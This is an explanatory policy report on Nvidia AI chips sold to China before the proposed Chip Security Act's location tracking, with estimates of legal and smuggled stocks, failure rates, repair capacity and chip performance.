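# What AI Systems Can Be Trained and Run on Chips Sold Before Chip Tracking

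## Chips sold before tracking, and the question they raise

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the matrix arithmetic that modern AI systems depend on. Most are derived from the graphics processing unit (GPU), and the American company Nvidia designs most of the accelerators on the market. Since October 2022, the United States has limited which accelerators companies may sell to China. Since May 2025, members of Congress have also been trying to require verification of exported chips' locations, mainly to catch smuggling. By the time any such requirement takes effect, buyers in China and elsewhere will hold millions of accelerators that nobody had to track. These chips are the pre-tracking stock. How much they matter depends on whether their owners can use them to build a dangerous AI system, or to run one that somebody else has built.

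### The computing behind an AI model

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and the arithmetic that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training means finding good values for those numbers. To train a language model, the developer feeds it text, measures the error in its predictions, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this over trillions of words. The total amount of arithmetic is the model's training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and the largest models since then have taken well over a hundred times as much.

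Inference means running the finished model to produce output. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, though a service with many users still needs a lot of chips. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, which can change its behaviour or add a skill with a small fraction of the original compute. Some developers keep their weights secret and sell access, while others publish them. Anyone with enough hardware can download, run and fine-tune these open-weight models, and the developer cannot withdraw them afterwards.

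So the same pile of chips may be far too small to train a given model and quite large enough to run it.

### Four chips and three export rules

Much of the stock in China consists of four Nvidia chip models. The A100 came out in 2020, when ordinary Chinese companies could buy as many as they liked. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, began to require a licence to export chips that had both fast arithmetic and fast links to neighbouring chips. The A100 had both, so Nvidia slowed the links and sold the result as the A800. In 2023 it did the same with its newer H100, and sold that version as the H800.

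BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the condition on links and limiting arithmetic performance, both in total and per unit of chip area. The A800 and H800 then needed a licence too. Nvidia next designed the H20, which had much slower arithmetic but fast memory and links. It sold the H20 until April 2025, when the government told it that this chip also needed a licence. Chips like these, designed to stay under the limits in force when they were sold, are called export-compliant chips.

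| Chip | Nvidia generation | Sold to China without a licence | What ended those sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Ampere | 2020 to 2022 | Rule of October 2022 |
| A800 | Ampere | Late 2022 to October 2023 | Rule of October 2023 |
| H800 | Hopper | 2023, until October | Rule of October 2023 |
| H20 | Hopper | 2024 to April 2025 | Licence requirement of April 2025 |

Each rule applied to future sales. None required buyers to return chips or switch them off, so any chips Nvidia had delivered by the cut-off legally stayed in use.

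Policy has moved back and forth since. In summer 2025, the Trump administration agreed to license H20 sales in return for a share of the revenue, while Beijing discouraged Chinese firms from buying. In December 2025, the president said he would allow sales of the H200, a stronger chip than any of the four. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Washington still permits H200 sales to China case by case, but that Nvidia has stopped making the chip. Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter. No statute required location checks on any of these deliveries, so they also count as chips sold before tracking.

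The chips sold before tracking also include smuggled ones. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a Financial Times investigation that traced $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China over three months. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, once denied that there was any evidence of diversion, but at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 he acknowledged that smugglers are bringing computers with Nvidia chips into China.

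### What the Chip Security Act would require

The main American proposal for tracking chips is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 alongside a House version from Bill Huizenga, Bill Foster and others. It aims to stop chips from reaching China through shell companies. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, described to Transformer how a shell company in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them on to China and disappears.

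*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), the version offered in the House in June 2026, gives the Secretary of Commerce one year from enactment to impose its main requirement. Any covered chip "exported, reexported, or in-country-transferred" to or within a foreign country must then carry, or come under, a "chip security mechanism". The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern. These destinations include China and every other country under a US arms embargo.

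Periodic audits at the customer's site would count as a "mechanism", and so would periodic statements from a trusted American operator that all its chips are present. The more technical option is a ping, in which a "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip sends back a signed reply, and the server times the round trip. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply after *t* milliseconds puts the chip within 150 × *t* kilometres of the server. Shenzhen is roughly 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip moved to Shenzhen could not answer a Kuala Lumpur server in less than about 17 milliseconds, however good the network.

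Timing of this kind can only narrow a chip's location to a circle. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but it doesn't show who is using the chip, which matters when a Chinese firm rents it over the internet.

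Huizenga's scheme does not apply to chips inside the United States. Its clauses also specify that it does not direct the Secretary to require a location mechanism that needs physical changes to hardware, or any mechanism that could impair the chip, such as a kill switch. These clauses do not forbid such requirements, but an agency would have a hard time reading a hardware mandate into them.

### How far the text reaches chips already delivered

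An A100 that a Chinese cloud company bought in 2021 and still runs in the same hall would count as a covered product, because the definition depends on export classification (chiefly the number 3A090), not date of manufacture. But the requirement would not apply while the chip stays with its owner, because it covers a product that "is exported" and this chip has already been exported. A parallel clause on later, enhanced mechanisms makes the timing explicit with the phrase "at the time the product is exported".

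Tracking this chip would reveal little anyway, because the mechanism exists to detect illegal diversion and Nvidia sold the chip lawfully to a Chinese customer. A ping would only confirm that it is in China. The same goes for A800s, H800s and H20s that Nvidia sold there openly. The H20 may not be a covered product, since Nvidia designed it to fall below the 3A090 limits. However, the definition also includes "functionally equivalent or substantially similar items", which Commerce could read broadly.

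The words "in-country-transferred" cover more cases. In US export law, an in-country transfer is a change of end use or end user within the same foreign country, so a chip can undergo one without moving. Data centres sell a good deal of used equipment over the years. If the cloud company sells its old A100s to another Chinese firm, the duty applies on paper, but both firms are in China and may have no dealings with Commerce. The clause should have more effect in a place like Malaysia, where an owner of old chips usually wants to keep buying new ones.

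The duty has another weakness when chips are smuggled from a third country. It covers moving a 2023 chip from Malaysia to China, which is a re-export, but the smuggler is the person who would have to comply. The mechanism can detect smuggling only if it is in place beforehand, so a chip that left the United States without one gives no signal when it disappears.

The clause with the longest reach is an enforcement power in Huizenga's text. It would let the Secretary verify the ownership and location of a covered chip that "has been exported", which plainly includes chips exported years ago, and keep a record of where each one is and who uses it. But the Secretary would not have to use this power, and the accompanying authority to demand information covers people who design, sell or handle a chip "being exported", wording that fits a current shipment much better than an old one. Inspectors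 could visit a data centre in a cooperative country and count its A100s, but in China they would need Beijing's consent.

Another measure already regulates the use of some installed chips. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires overseas data centres to have a licence if they supply China-headquartered firms with more than 12 million points of processing performance. Data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to comply. If these points are on the "total processing performance" scale that the export rules use, where an A100 scores 4,992, the limit is about 2,400 A100s. The rule does not cover chips inside China.

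### Where the Act stands

The Act's deadlines have lengthened and its requirements have weakened as it has moved through Congress. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compared the bill of May 2025 with the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. The deadline for the first mechanisms went from 180 days to one year. The assessment of stronger mechanisms went from one year to two, with up to two more years before Commerce imposes them, and a "shall" became a "may". Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the June text confirms the comparison. The March version also called for verification "to the maximum extent practicable", but the June version calls for it only to the extent consistent with recommendations that Commerce itself will write.

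These delays increase the number of chips sold before tracking begins. If the Act becomes law in December 2026 and Commerce takes the full year it is allowed, no accelerator exported before December 2027 will have been legally required to carry a tracking mechanism.

The Act looks likely to pass. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal, who draws partly on Bloomberg, writes that Scott's was the last approval needed and that House and Senate leaders had already consented. As of 4 December the leaders had not released the final text, so its exact wording was still open. In Faisal's summary, Commerce would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips "shipped abroad".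 That matches the June version on the two points that matter most for older chips: shipment triggers the requirement, and counting chips can replace electronic tracking.

### Whether a software update could track older chips

Even if the law covered old chips, a ping would be useful only if the chip could prove which chip it is. Otherwise the owner could keep the chip in Shenzhen and have another machine in Malaysia answer. This proof, called attestation, relies on a secret key fixed in the chip at manufacture. The chip signs its reply with the key, and a server checks the signature.

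The technical case for adding location verification to Hopper chips, which include the H100, H200, H800 and H20, is fairly good. Transformer reports that ping-based verification has been successfully demonstrated on H100s, with ordinary rented cloud servers as landmarks. James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, told the outlet that Nvidia's documentation shows that the processors already contain the necessary key. IAPS researchers estimated that a firmware update (a change to the low-level software that controls the chip) might cost less than $1 million and take as little as six months. They also allowed for 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, for a total of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is very little for a company of Nvidia's size.

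The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the Act's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Foster says Nvidia's staff privately told him "of course we can do this". MIT Technology Review published his account, and Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises it. Nvidia put nothing in writing. The remark was also about the bill's measures in general, which apply mainly to new chips, so it is weak evidence about whether old chips can be tracked.

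Nvidia's actual product does less than the demonstration. Its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, supports Hopper and the two newer generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but offers attestation only on the newer two. An operator of H20s, which are Hopper chips, can therefore use the service to list its chips, but without the cryptographic proof that would make the list hard to fake. The limitation is probably in the software rather than the hardware, since an H100, also a Hopper chip, has already produced such proof in a test.

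The A100 and A800 are a harder case because their generation, Ampere, is not on the list of supported chips. However, Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, a technical reference for its attestation software, includes a check that the reporting chip's architecture is "AMPERE or HOPPER", so the engineers evidently expected reports from some Ampere chips. That does not establish that the A100s now in service hold a usable key, and it would be unwise to base a policy on it.

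The bigger obstacle is that owners have to cooperate. Nvidia introduced the software as an opt-in service, and the customer installs the monitoring agent. An owner can decline the update or keep the machines off the internet. Nvidia has some leverage over customers who want more chips, and it has begun to use it. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out accelerators) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. According to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), the tool currently monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, and Nvidia will also continue its post-shipment verifications at customers' sites. Voltgrid News notes that the company gave no start date or list of chip models.

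The threat of losing supply matters less to a Chinese owner of A800s, because US law already keeps Nvidia's best chips from that customer. Tom's Hardware reports that China's main cybersecurity regulator has also summoned Nvidia for questioning over the regulator's concerns about verification functions. So most Hopper and Ampere chips in China would probably stay untracked, even if every one held a perfect key.

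### Two routes to a dangerous system

Most of these chips probably won't be located remotely, and the location of those Nvidia sold openly in China was never secret. The important question is how the owners use the chips, which could become dangerous in two ways.

An owner could train a new model, which takes a large number of chips working together for weeks or months. The total FLOP the chips can deliver in that time limits how capable the model can be. This limit rises over time because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less training compute. Chips that would not have been enough to train a given model in 2023 might be enough a few years later, if they still work.

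An owner could also run an open-weight model, or fine-tune it for some harmful purpose. The developer has already trained the model on its own chips, so the new user needs only enough memory to hold the weights and enough speed to get answers at a useful rate. A few servers can be enough. The capability of the system then depends much less on the size of the chip stock than on which models other people have published.

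## How many of these chips exist and how many still work

Nvidia does not publish how many A100s or H20s it has sold, so outsiders have to estimate the numbers from its revenue. The most detailed attempt is *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI and AI hardware.

### From revenue to chips

Every quarter Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing hardware. Epoch AI splits that revenue among chip models, relying mostly on what Nvidia's executives tell investors about the mix. It then divides each model's share by an estimated average price to estimate how many were sold.

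Nvidia's revenue gives a simple estimate of how many H20s it sold. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia earned $102.3 billion from computing hardware, about 13% of it ($13.3 billion) from H20s. At an average price of $12,200, that is about 1.1 million chips. Epoch's full model, which works quarter by quarter, gives about 960,000 for calendar 2024, and analysts quoted by Reuters put that year's shipments at about 1 million.

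Epoch's estimate is weakest on price. It assumes an H20 sold for between $10,000 and $15,000 in 2024, and the same $13.3 billion buys 1.3 million chips at the lowest price but fewer than 900,000 at the highest. The split between chip models is also uncertain. Nvidia has apparently never reported A800 or H800 revenue separately, so Epoch infers both from China's share of sales in the months when those chips were legal. Some revenue also comes from complete servers, which include parts other than accelerators. Epoch accounts for these uncertainties with a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value for each uncertain input from its plausible range, calculates the chip count, and repeats this thousands of times to show how widely the results vary. For most of the resulting 90% ranges, the high end is about twice the low end.

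Nvidia's own figures provide one good check on the method. Jensen Huang disclosed that by October 2025 Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million newer Blackwell chips, not counting China. Epoch's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, about 8% too high and 15% too low. That is pretty good for an outside estimate, but the check does not cover chips shipped to China, which matter most here.

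### What Nvidia sold to China legally

Aqib Zakaria used Epoch's figures for a wider count in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in 2026 by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology. Epoch and Zakaria both add up different chips in H100-equivalents (H100e). A chip's H100e value is its peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of an Nvidia H100. An A100 can do 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second and an H100 about 1,979 trillion, so an A100 counts as 0.32 H100e.

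| Chip | Number sold to China | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 198,000 | 0.32 | 62,000 |
| A800 | 121,000 | 0.32 | 38,000 |
| H800 | 116,000 | 1.00 | 116,000 |
| H20 | 1,495,000 | 0.15 | 224,000 |
| All four | 1,931,000 | 0.23 | 441,000 |

More than three quarters of these chips are H20s, but they supply only half of the arithmetic. The H800s are 6% of the chips and supply a quarter of it. (The H100e measure undersells the H20 for running models, which depends heavily on memory speed.)

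The A100 row is the least certain. The A100 was sold worldwide, so China's share is an estimate, which Epoch AI puts at between 10% and 20%. Epoch's quarterly table shows about 590,000 A100s sold worldwide in the first nine months of 2022, which would mean 59,000 to 118,000 for China. ChinaTalk's figure of 198,000 also covers 2020 and 2021, which Epoch's table leaves out, so the two figures could both be right, but this is hard to confirm. Halving the A100 count would lower the total by only 7%.

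The H20 row is slightly too high, because it counts every H20 as sold to China. Nvidia sold roughly $500 million worth of H20s to a customer outside China in the last quarter of sales. That is around 40,000 chips, or 3% of the row.

Zakaria adds about 22,000 H100e of chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor. This brings the estimate of China's legal purchases, the part of its stock that outsiders know best, to a little over 460,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 395,000 to 570,000.

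### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Every smuggled chip has to leave the legitimate supply chain and reach a buyer in China, so Epoch estimated the total at each point and combined the two estimates.

On the supply side, Epoch listed a dozen alleged cases from indictments and press investigations. They add up to about 157,000 chips, equivalent in computing power to about 282,000 H100s. Two cases account for nearly 90% of that computing power. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia accounted for about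 86,000 when it inspected Megaspeed's sites.

Epoch then adjusted the total from this list downward, because courts have not tested most of the allegations and some diverted chips may never have reached China. The indictment in the Supermicro case, for example, explicitly states only that $510 million worth of servers arrived there. Epoch also adjusted the total upward to account for undetected diversion. It assumed that journalists and the authorities detect about a quarter of diversion, a figure influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allowed for anything between 10% and 80%. The resulting median was 530,000 H100e.

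The buyer-side estimate starts from China's grey market, where selling these chips is not illegal and dealers advertise openly. Epoch multiplied the number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each handles per year (204 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median estimate was about 700,000 H100e.

Much of this second method comes from CNAS (2025), a study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The study found 132 listings for export-controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Where sellers gave their stock, the numbers implied that about 100,000 H100s were on offer in December 2024. The study describes these data as patchy and likely unreliable, and several dealers may well have advertised the same chips.

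The closeness of the two medians is perhaps only slightly reassuring, because both depend on a guess about how much smuggling goes undetected. A detection rate of 10% implies eight times as much smuggling as a rate of 80%. Trade statistics provide separate evidence. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the missing $3.2 billion was spent on the same mix of chips as in the Supermicro case, about 100,000 chips, or 180,000 H100e, would have passed through Malaysia. So smuggling probably did total hundreds of thousands of H100e, but the trade statistics don't narrow the range much.

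ChinaTalk's own estimate of smuggling is lower, at 452,000 H100e, mainly because Zakaria assumed fewer Blackwell chips. Epoch thinks that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, and that most of those smuggled in 2024 were H100s and H200s. Smugglers have reason to favor powerful chips, since they take the same risk for weaker ones. With this mix, the average smuggled chip has about 1.4 H100e of computing power, six times as much as the average chip that Nvidia sold to China legally. Epoch estimates that fewer than half a million chips were smuggled, but that together they have more computing power than all 1.9 million legal ones.

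Together, the legal Nvidia chips and the smuggled ones come to roughly 1.1 million H100e.

### The rest of China's computing power

ChinaTalk's total for China is much larger, at 2.8 million H100e (range 1.8 million to 4.8 million). It includes about 900,000 H100e of Chinese-made chips, mostly from Huawei, and about 1 million H100e that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. American tracking rules would not apply to the Chinese-made chips, no matter when they were sold. These chips make up a growing share of the total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has passed Nvidia as the country's biggest supplier of AI computing power, measured by the chips' rated speeds.

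Nick Corvino tested this total for ChinaTalk by estimating how much computing China's chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, surveillance and model training require. He concluded that the country needs at least 558,000 H100e. He then assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are busy at a given moment, because many are in transit, newly installed or waiting between training runs. Dividing 558,000 by 20% gives about 2.8 million H100e, the same as Zakaria's total.

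The match is weaker evidence than it looks because the estimate depends on Corvino's guess that 20% of the chips are busy. If 10% are busy, the answer is 5.6 million, and if 30% are, it is 1.9 million. Corvino acknowledges this and says he based the 20% on conversations and other people's estimates. His lower figure of 558,000 is more informative because it does not depend on that guess. It suggests that China could not do its present AI work with only its 441,000 H100e of legal Nvidia chips.

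### A shrinking share of the world's computing power

Epoch estimates that the main chip designers had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025, at least half of it in that year. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) then held around 71% of the world's AI computing power. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, had about 850,000 H100e, and Elon Musk's company xAI had about 550,000. The four chip models that Nvidia sold to China were spread among the companies and universities that bought them, and together they provided less computing power than xAI had at a couple of sites.

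The world total is also growing fast. Epoch AI found that the total computing power of newly sold chips has doubled about every nine months since 2024, so each year's sales are about 2.5 times the last. The table below starts from 10 million H100e sold in 2025, assuming that this rate continues and that the Chinese stock stays fixed, with no chips failing.

| End of year | World stock (H100e) | Share of legal Nvidia chips in China (441,000) | Share with smuggled chips added (1.1 million) |
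|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 million | 2.2% | 5.5% |
| 2026 | 45 million | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| 2027 | 108 million | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| 2028 | 264 million | 0.2% | 0.4% |

The later rows are extrapolated, and Epoch sees some signs that growth is slowing, though they are not statistically significant. Slower growth would only delay the decline. As an example of the recent pace, Broadcom alone shipped 2 million H100e of Google's own AI chips in the third quarter of 2026, more than four times the legal Nvidia stock in China.

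But the old chips keep their speed when other people buy new ones. In 2028 the legal stock could still have the computing power of 441,000 H100s, minus whatever had broken. For comparison, Nvidia sold about 422,000 H100s outside China in the last quarter of 2023, when they were the best chips on sale.

If the Commerce Department takes until December 2027 to impose the first requirement, nearly all of the 108 million H100e in the table's third row will have been sold before tracking begins. American owners will probably hold most of that computing power, and the Chip Security Act would not apply to it. Still, at this rate of growth, each year of delay adds more untracked computing power than all previous years combined.

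### How often accelerators fail

All of these figures count chips delivered, including those that no longer work. Epoch does not model retirements, and ChinaTalk does not subtract chips that have burnt out. This hardly affects the world total, because most of the stock is new, but it matters more for a stock that gets no additions, since every failure makes it smaller.

The best-known failure data come from Meta, which trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days and attributes 148 of them to faulty GPUs and another 72 to the GPUs' memory. Those 220 faults equal 1.3% of the number of chips in 54 days, or about 9% a year.

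The 9% figure is almost certainly too high as a rate of permanent chip failure. Meta counted stopped jobs, not scrapped chips, and technicians can return many faulty chips to service by resetting or repairing them. The cluster was also fairly new, and electronics tend to fail most often when they are new or near the end of their lives.

*Story of Two GPUs* (Cui et al., 2025) followed 1,056 A100s and H100s in Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, for two and a half years. Memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent on an H100 as on an A100, though the H100's other critical components were more reliable. The paper concludes that a larger system would need about 5% spare capacity to cover failures. The study counted errors, and most errors do not destroy the chip. Its results suggest that the older A100s are not especially fragile, and that an operator can cope with the usual faults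 by keeping a modest number of spares.

Neither study measured how many chips die for good, which is the number one would really want.

### How long owners keep them

Owners also retire chips that still work, because newer ones do the same job more cheaply. Epoch puts the typical lifespan of an Nvidia AI chip at three to six years but calls the exact figure controversial. The oldest A100s are now past six years. Amazon said in 2026 that it had not retired any of its A100 servers. This is strong evidence that these chips can last, since Amazon could afford to replace them. Epoch also assumes that CoreWeave will retire nothing in 2026, because customers still want older generations.

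Black-market purchases support the same conclusion. Epoch and CNAS disagree about the mix of chips smuggled in 2024, but their estimates imply that between a sixth and a third were A100s. Buyers paid above list price and took some risk to get a design that was then four years old.

The main reason to scrap a working A100 is electricity. An A100 draws up to 400 watts and a B200, a Blackwell chip, draws up to 1,200, but the B200 does about eight times as much arithmetic, so the A100 uses about 2.7 times as much electricity for the same work. An American cloud company that is short of power therefore has good reason to replace its A100s with B200s. A Chinese company cannot legally buy the B200, so its alternative may be a Huawei chip or nothing. Electricity also costs little compared with the chip itself. Data centres use about twice the power that their chips draw, so an A100 in constant use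 takes about 7,000 kilowatt-hours a year. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs $560, while the chip cost at least $10,000.

So Chinese owners will probably run their chips until they break.

### What would be left after five years

These estimates assume that a fixed percentage of working chips fails permanently each year. If every fault in Meta's 9% annual rate were permanent, 624 out of 1,000 chips would still work after five years (0.91⁵ = 0.624). If only one fault in three were permanent, the annual loss would be 3%, and 859 would still work (0.97⁵ = 0.859). The 3% is a guess, but a rate well below 9% seems right.

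As of December 2026, the A100s in China's legal stock are about five years old on average, the A800s and H800s about three and a half, and the H20s about two. The table applies both rates over those ages, and then over another five years.

| Chip | Delivered (H100e) | Working in Dec 2026, at 3% | Working in Dec 2026, at 9% | Working in Dec 2031, at 3% | Working in Dec 2031, at 9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
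| A100 | 62,000 | 54,000 | 39,000 | 46,000 | 24,000 |
| A800 | 38,000 | 34,000 | 27,000 | 29,000 | 17,000 |
| H800 | 116,000 | 105,000 | 84,000 | 90,000 | 52,000 |
| H20 | 224,000 | 210,000 | 185,000 | 181,000 | 116,000 |
| All four | 441,000 | 403,000 | 335,000 | 346,000 | 209,000 |

About three quarters to nine tenths of the legal stock should still work today. Even at the pessimistic failure rate, nearly half would still work at the end of 2031. The 2031 columns are less reliable because they assume a fixed failure rate, while actual rates may rise sharply as chips age. This is especially true for A100s that would be ten years old by then. But wear over the next few years affects the estimate of the legal stock less than the factor-of-two uncertainty in many chip counts, and far less than the uncertainty about smuggling affects the total.

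### Repair without Nvidia

Repair matters more than one would think from the survival rates, because accelerators for large-scale training usually sit in servers of eight. If nobody replaced dead chips, the chance that a server still had all eight working after five years would be 0.859⁸, or 30%, at the lower failure rate and 0.624⁸, or 2%, at the higher one. An owner who could not open the servers would therefore have many working chips but few complete servers. Technicians who can move good chips out of damaged servers can get nearly all of those chips back into full sets of eight. This takes skill and suitable tools, but no new chips from Nvidia.

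This may not hold for smuggled chips. Zakaria says that Nvidia would not service large clusters of them, and he leaves open how well other engineers could. There is some evidence that they can. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small Chinese companies specialised in repairing banned Nvidia chips, and that one of them was handling up to 500 a month. Epoch estimates the smuggled stock at 466,000 chips, so an annual failure rate of 3% would mean about 14,000 failures a year, and a rate of 9% about 42,000. A firm repairing 500 chips a month could handle 6,000 a year. If a few of the other firms worked on a similar scale, the trade could already handle roughly the number of failures expected at the 3% rate, and it is likely to grow as the chips age.

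## What an older chip can and cannot do

A working A100 calculates as fast today as it did in 2020. How it compares with a newer chip depends on the job, because the bottleneck can be the chip's arithmetic, its memory or its links to other chips. When Nvidia designed its chips for China, the export rules limited the speed of links at first and of arithmetic later, but not of memory, so those chips are weak in some respects and fully competitive in others.

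### The specifications

The table compares the four chips with the H100 and the newer B200. Arithmetic rates are in trillions of operations a second.

| | A100 | A800 | H800 | H20 | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 arithmetic | 312 | 312 | 989 | 148 | 989 | 2,250 |
| FP8 arithmetic | none | none | 1,979 | 296 | 1,979 | 4,500 |
| INT8 arithmetic | 624 | 624 | 1,979 | 296 | 1,979 | 4,500 |
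| 4-bit arithmetic | 1,248 (INT4) | 1,248 (INT4) | none | none | none | about 9,000 (FP4) |
| Memory (GB) | 80 | 80 | 80 | 96 | 80 | 192 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.35 | 4.0 | 3.35 | 8.0 |
| Link speed (GB/s) | 600 | 400 | 400 | 900 | 900 | 1,800 |
| Maximum power (W) | 400 | 400–500 | 700 | 400–500 | 700 | 1,000–1,200 |

Most of the A100 column comes from Nvidia's A100 datasheet (2021), but the 4-bit rate comes from an earlier Nvidia datasheet. The A800 differs from the A100 only in its links, according to Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs*. The H20 column relies on press and third-party reports, which give different power figures. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) gives 400 watts, while arthurchiao.art's *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)* (2023) gives 500.

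The table lists the fastest version of each chip. Nvidia also sold an A100 with 40 GB of slower memory, and the H800 card tested in *Benchmarking and Dissecting the Nvidia Hopper GPU Architecture* (2024) had a memory bandwidth of only 2.0 TB/s. The sales estimates count all versions together, so the average chip in the stock is somewhat weaker than those in the table.

Nvidia's H100 page gives 1,979 trillion BF16 operations a second, twice the figure above, because it assumes structured sparsity, where half the weights are zeros in a fixed pattern and the chip skips them. Most models lack this pattern. The H200 has the same arithmetic rates as the H100, and Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA HGX H200 141GB 700W 8-GPU Board* lists them as 990 trillion without sparsity and 1,979 trillion with it. Comparing the A100's 312 trillion, which is a rate without sparsity, with the H100's 1,979 trillion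 doubles the real ratio between the two chips.

### Number formats, and what the A100 lacks

A number format specifies how many bits a chip uses for each number and what the bits mean. BF16 has 16 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent, which sets the number's rough size, and seven for its digits. FP8 applies the same scheme to eight bits, usually with four for the exponent and three for the digits. INT8 also has eight bits, but they represent one of 256 evenly spaced whole numbers, which software multiplies by a scale factor. A 4-bit format, such as INT4 or FP4, has only 16 possible values.

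Storing each parameter in fewer bits reduces the memory a model needs and the data the chip has to move. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB in BF16, 70 GB in an 8-bit format and 35 GB in a 4-bit one. Converting a trained model to a smaller format is called quantisation, and it usually makes the model slightly less accurate. A chip with circuits for the smaller format can also calculate about twice as fast each time the number of bits halves.

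The A100 handles INT8 and INT4, but Nvidia's technical introduction to the chip does not list FP8 among its formats. This matters most in training, where the corrections to the weights vary enormously in size and evenly spaced integers represent them poorly. A100 owners therefore normally train in BF16. An H100 is 3.2 times as fast as an A100 if both use BF16, but up to 6.3 times as fast if the H100 uses FP8. Nvidia projects a speedup of up to four times for training a model the size of GPT-3. Nvidia sells the chip, and its projection also assumes a faster network, but the figure is plausible because some steps of training still need higher precision than FP8.

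Running a finished model on an A100 is less of a problem. Software can keep the weights in four or eight bits and convert them to 16 just before each multiplication, which saves memory and reading time but not arithmetic. *Accelerating a Triton Fused Kernel for W4A16 Quantized Inference* (2024) describes a program that does this on both the A100 and the H100. Hopper chips need a similar workaround for 4-bit models because they have no FP4 arithmetic, so operators serve models in FP8 or with 4-bit weights, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM*. The B200 does have FP4, at about 29 times the A100's BF16 rate, so the gap between the A100 and the B200 is widest for work that tolerates very low precision.

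### Operations per byte

Whether arithmetic or memory sets the pace of a job follows from a simple ratio. Suppose a chip can perform *F* operations and read *B* bytes each second, and a job needs *W* operations and *D* bytes. The arithmetic takes *W*/*F* seconds and the reading takes *D*/*B* seconds. A chip can do both at once, so the slower of the two sets the time. Arithmetic is the bottleneck when *W*/*F* is greater than *D*/*B*, which is the same as saying that

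*W*/*D* > *F*/*B*.

The left side is the number of operations the job performs per byte it reads. The right side, called the ridge point, depends only on the chip. In BF16 it is 153 operations per byte for the A100 and A800, 295 for the H100 and H800, about 281 for the B200, and only 37 for the H20.

Most of a language model's work is multiplying tokens (words or pieces of words, in numerical form) by large tables of weights. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) calculates the ratio of operations to bytes for one such table. With *N* × *K* weights in BF16 and *M* tokens, the chip performs 2*MNK* operations and reads 2*NK* bytes of weights. If *M* is small, the weights make up nearly all the data, so the chip performs about *M* operations per byte.

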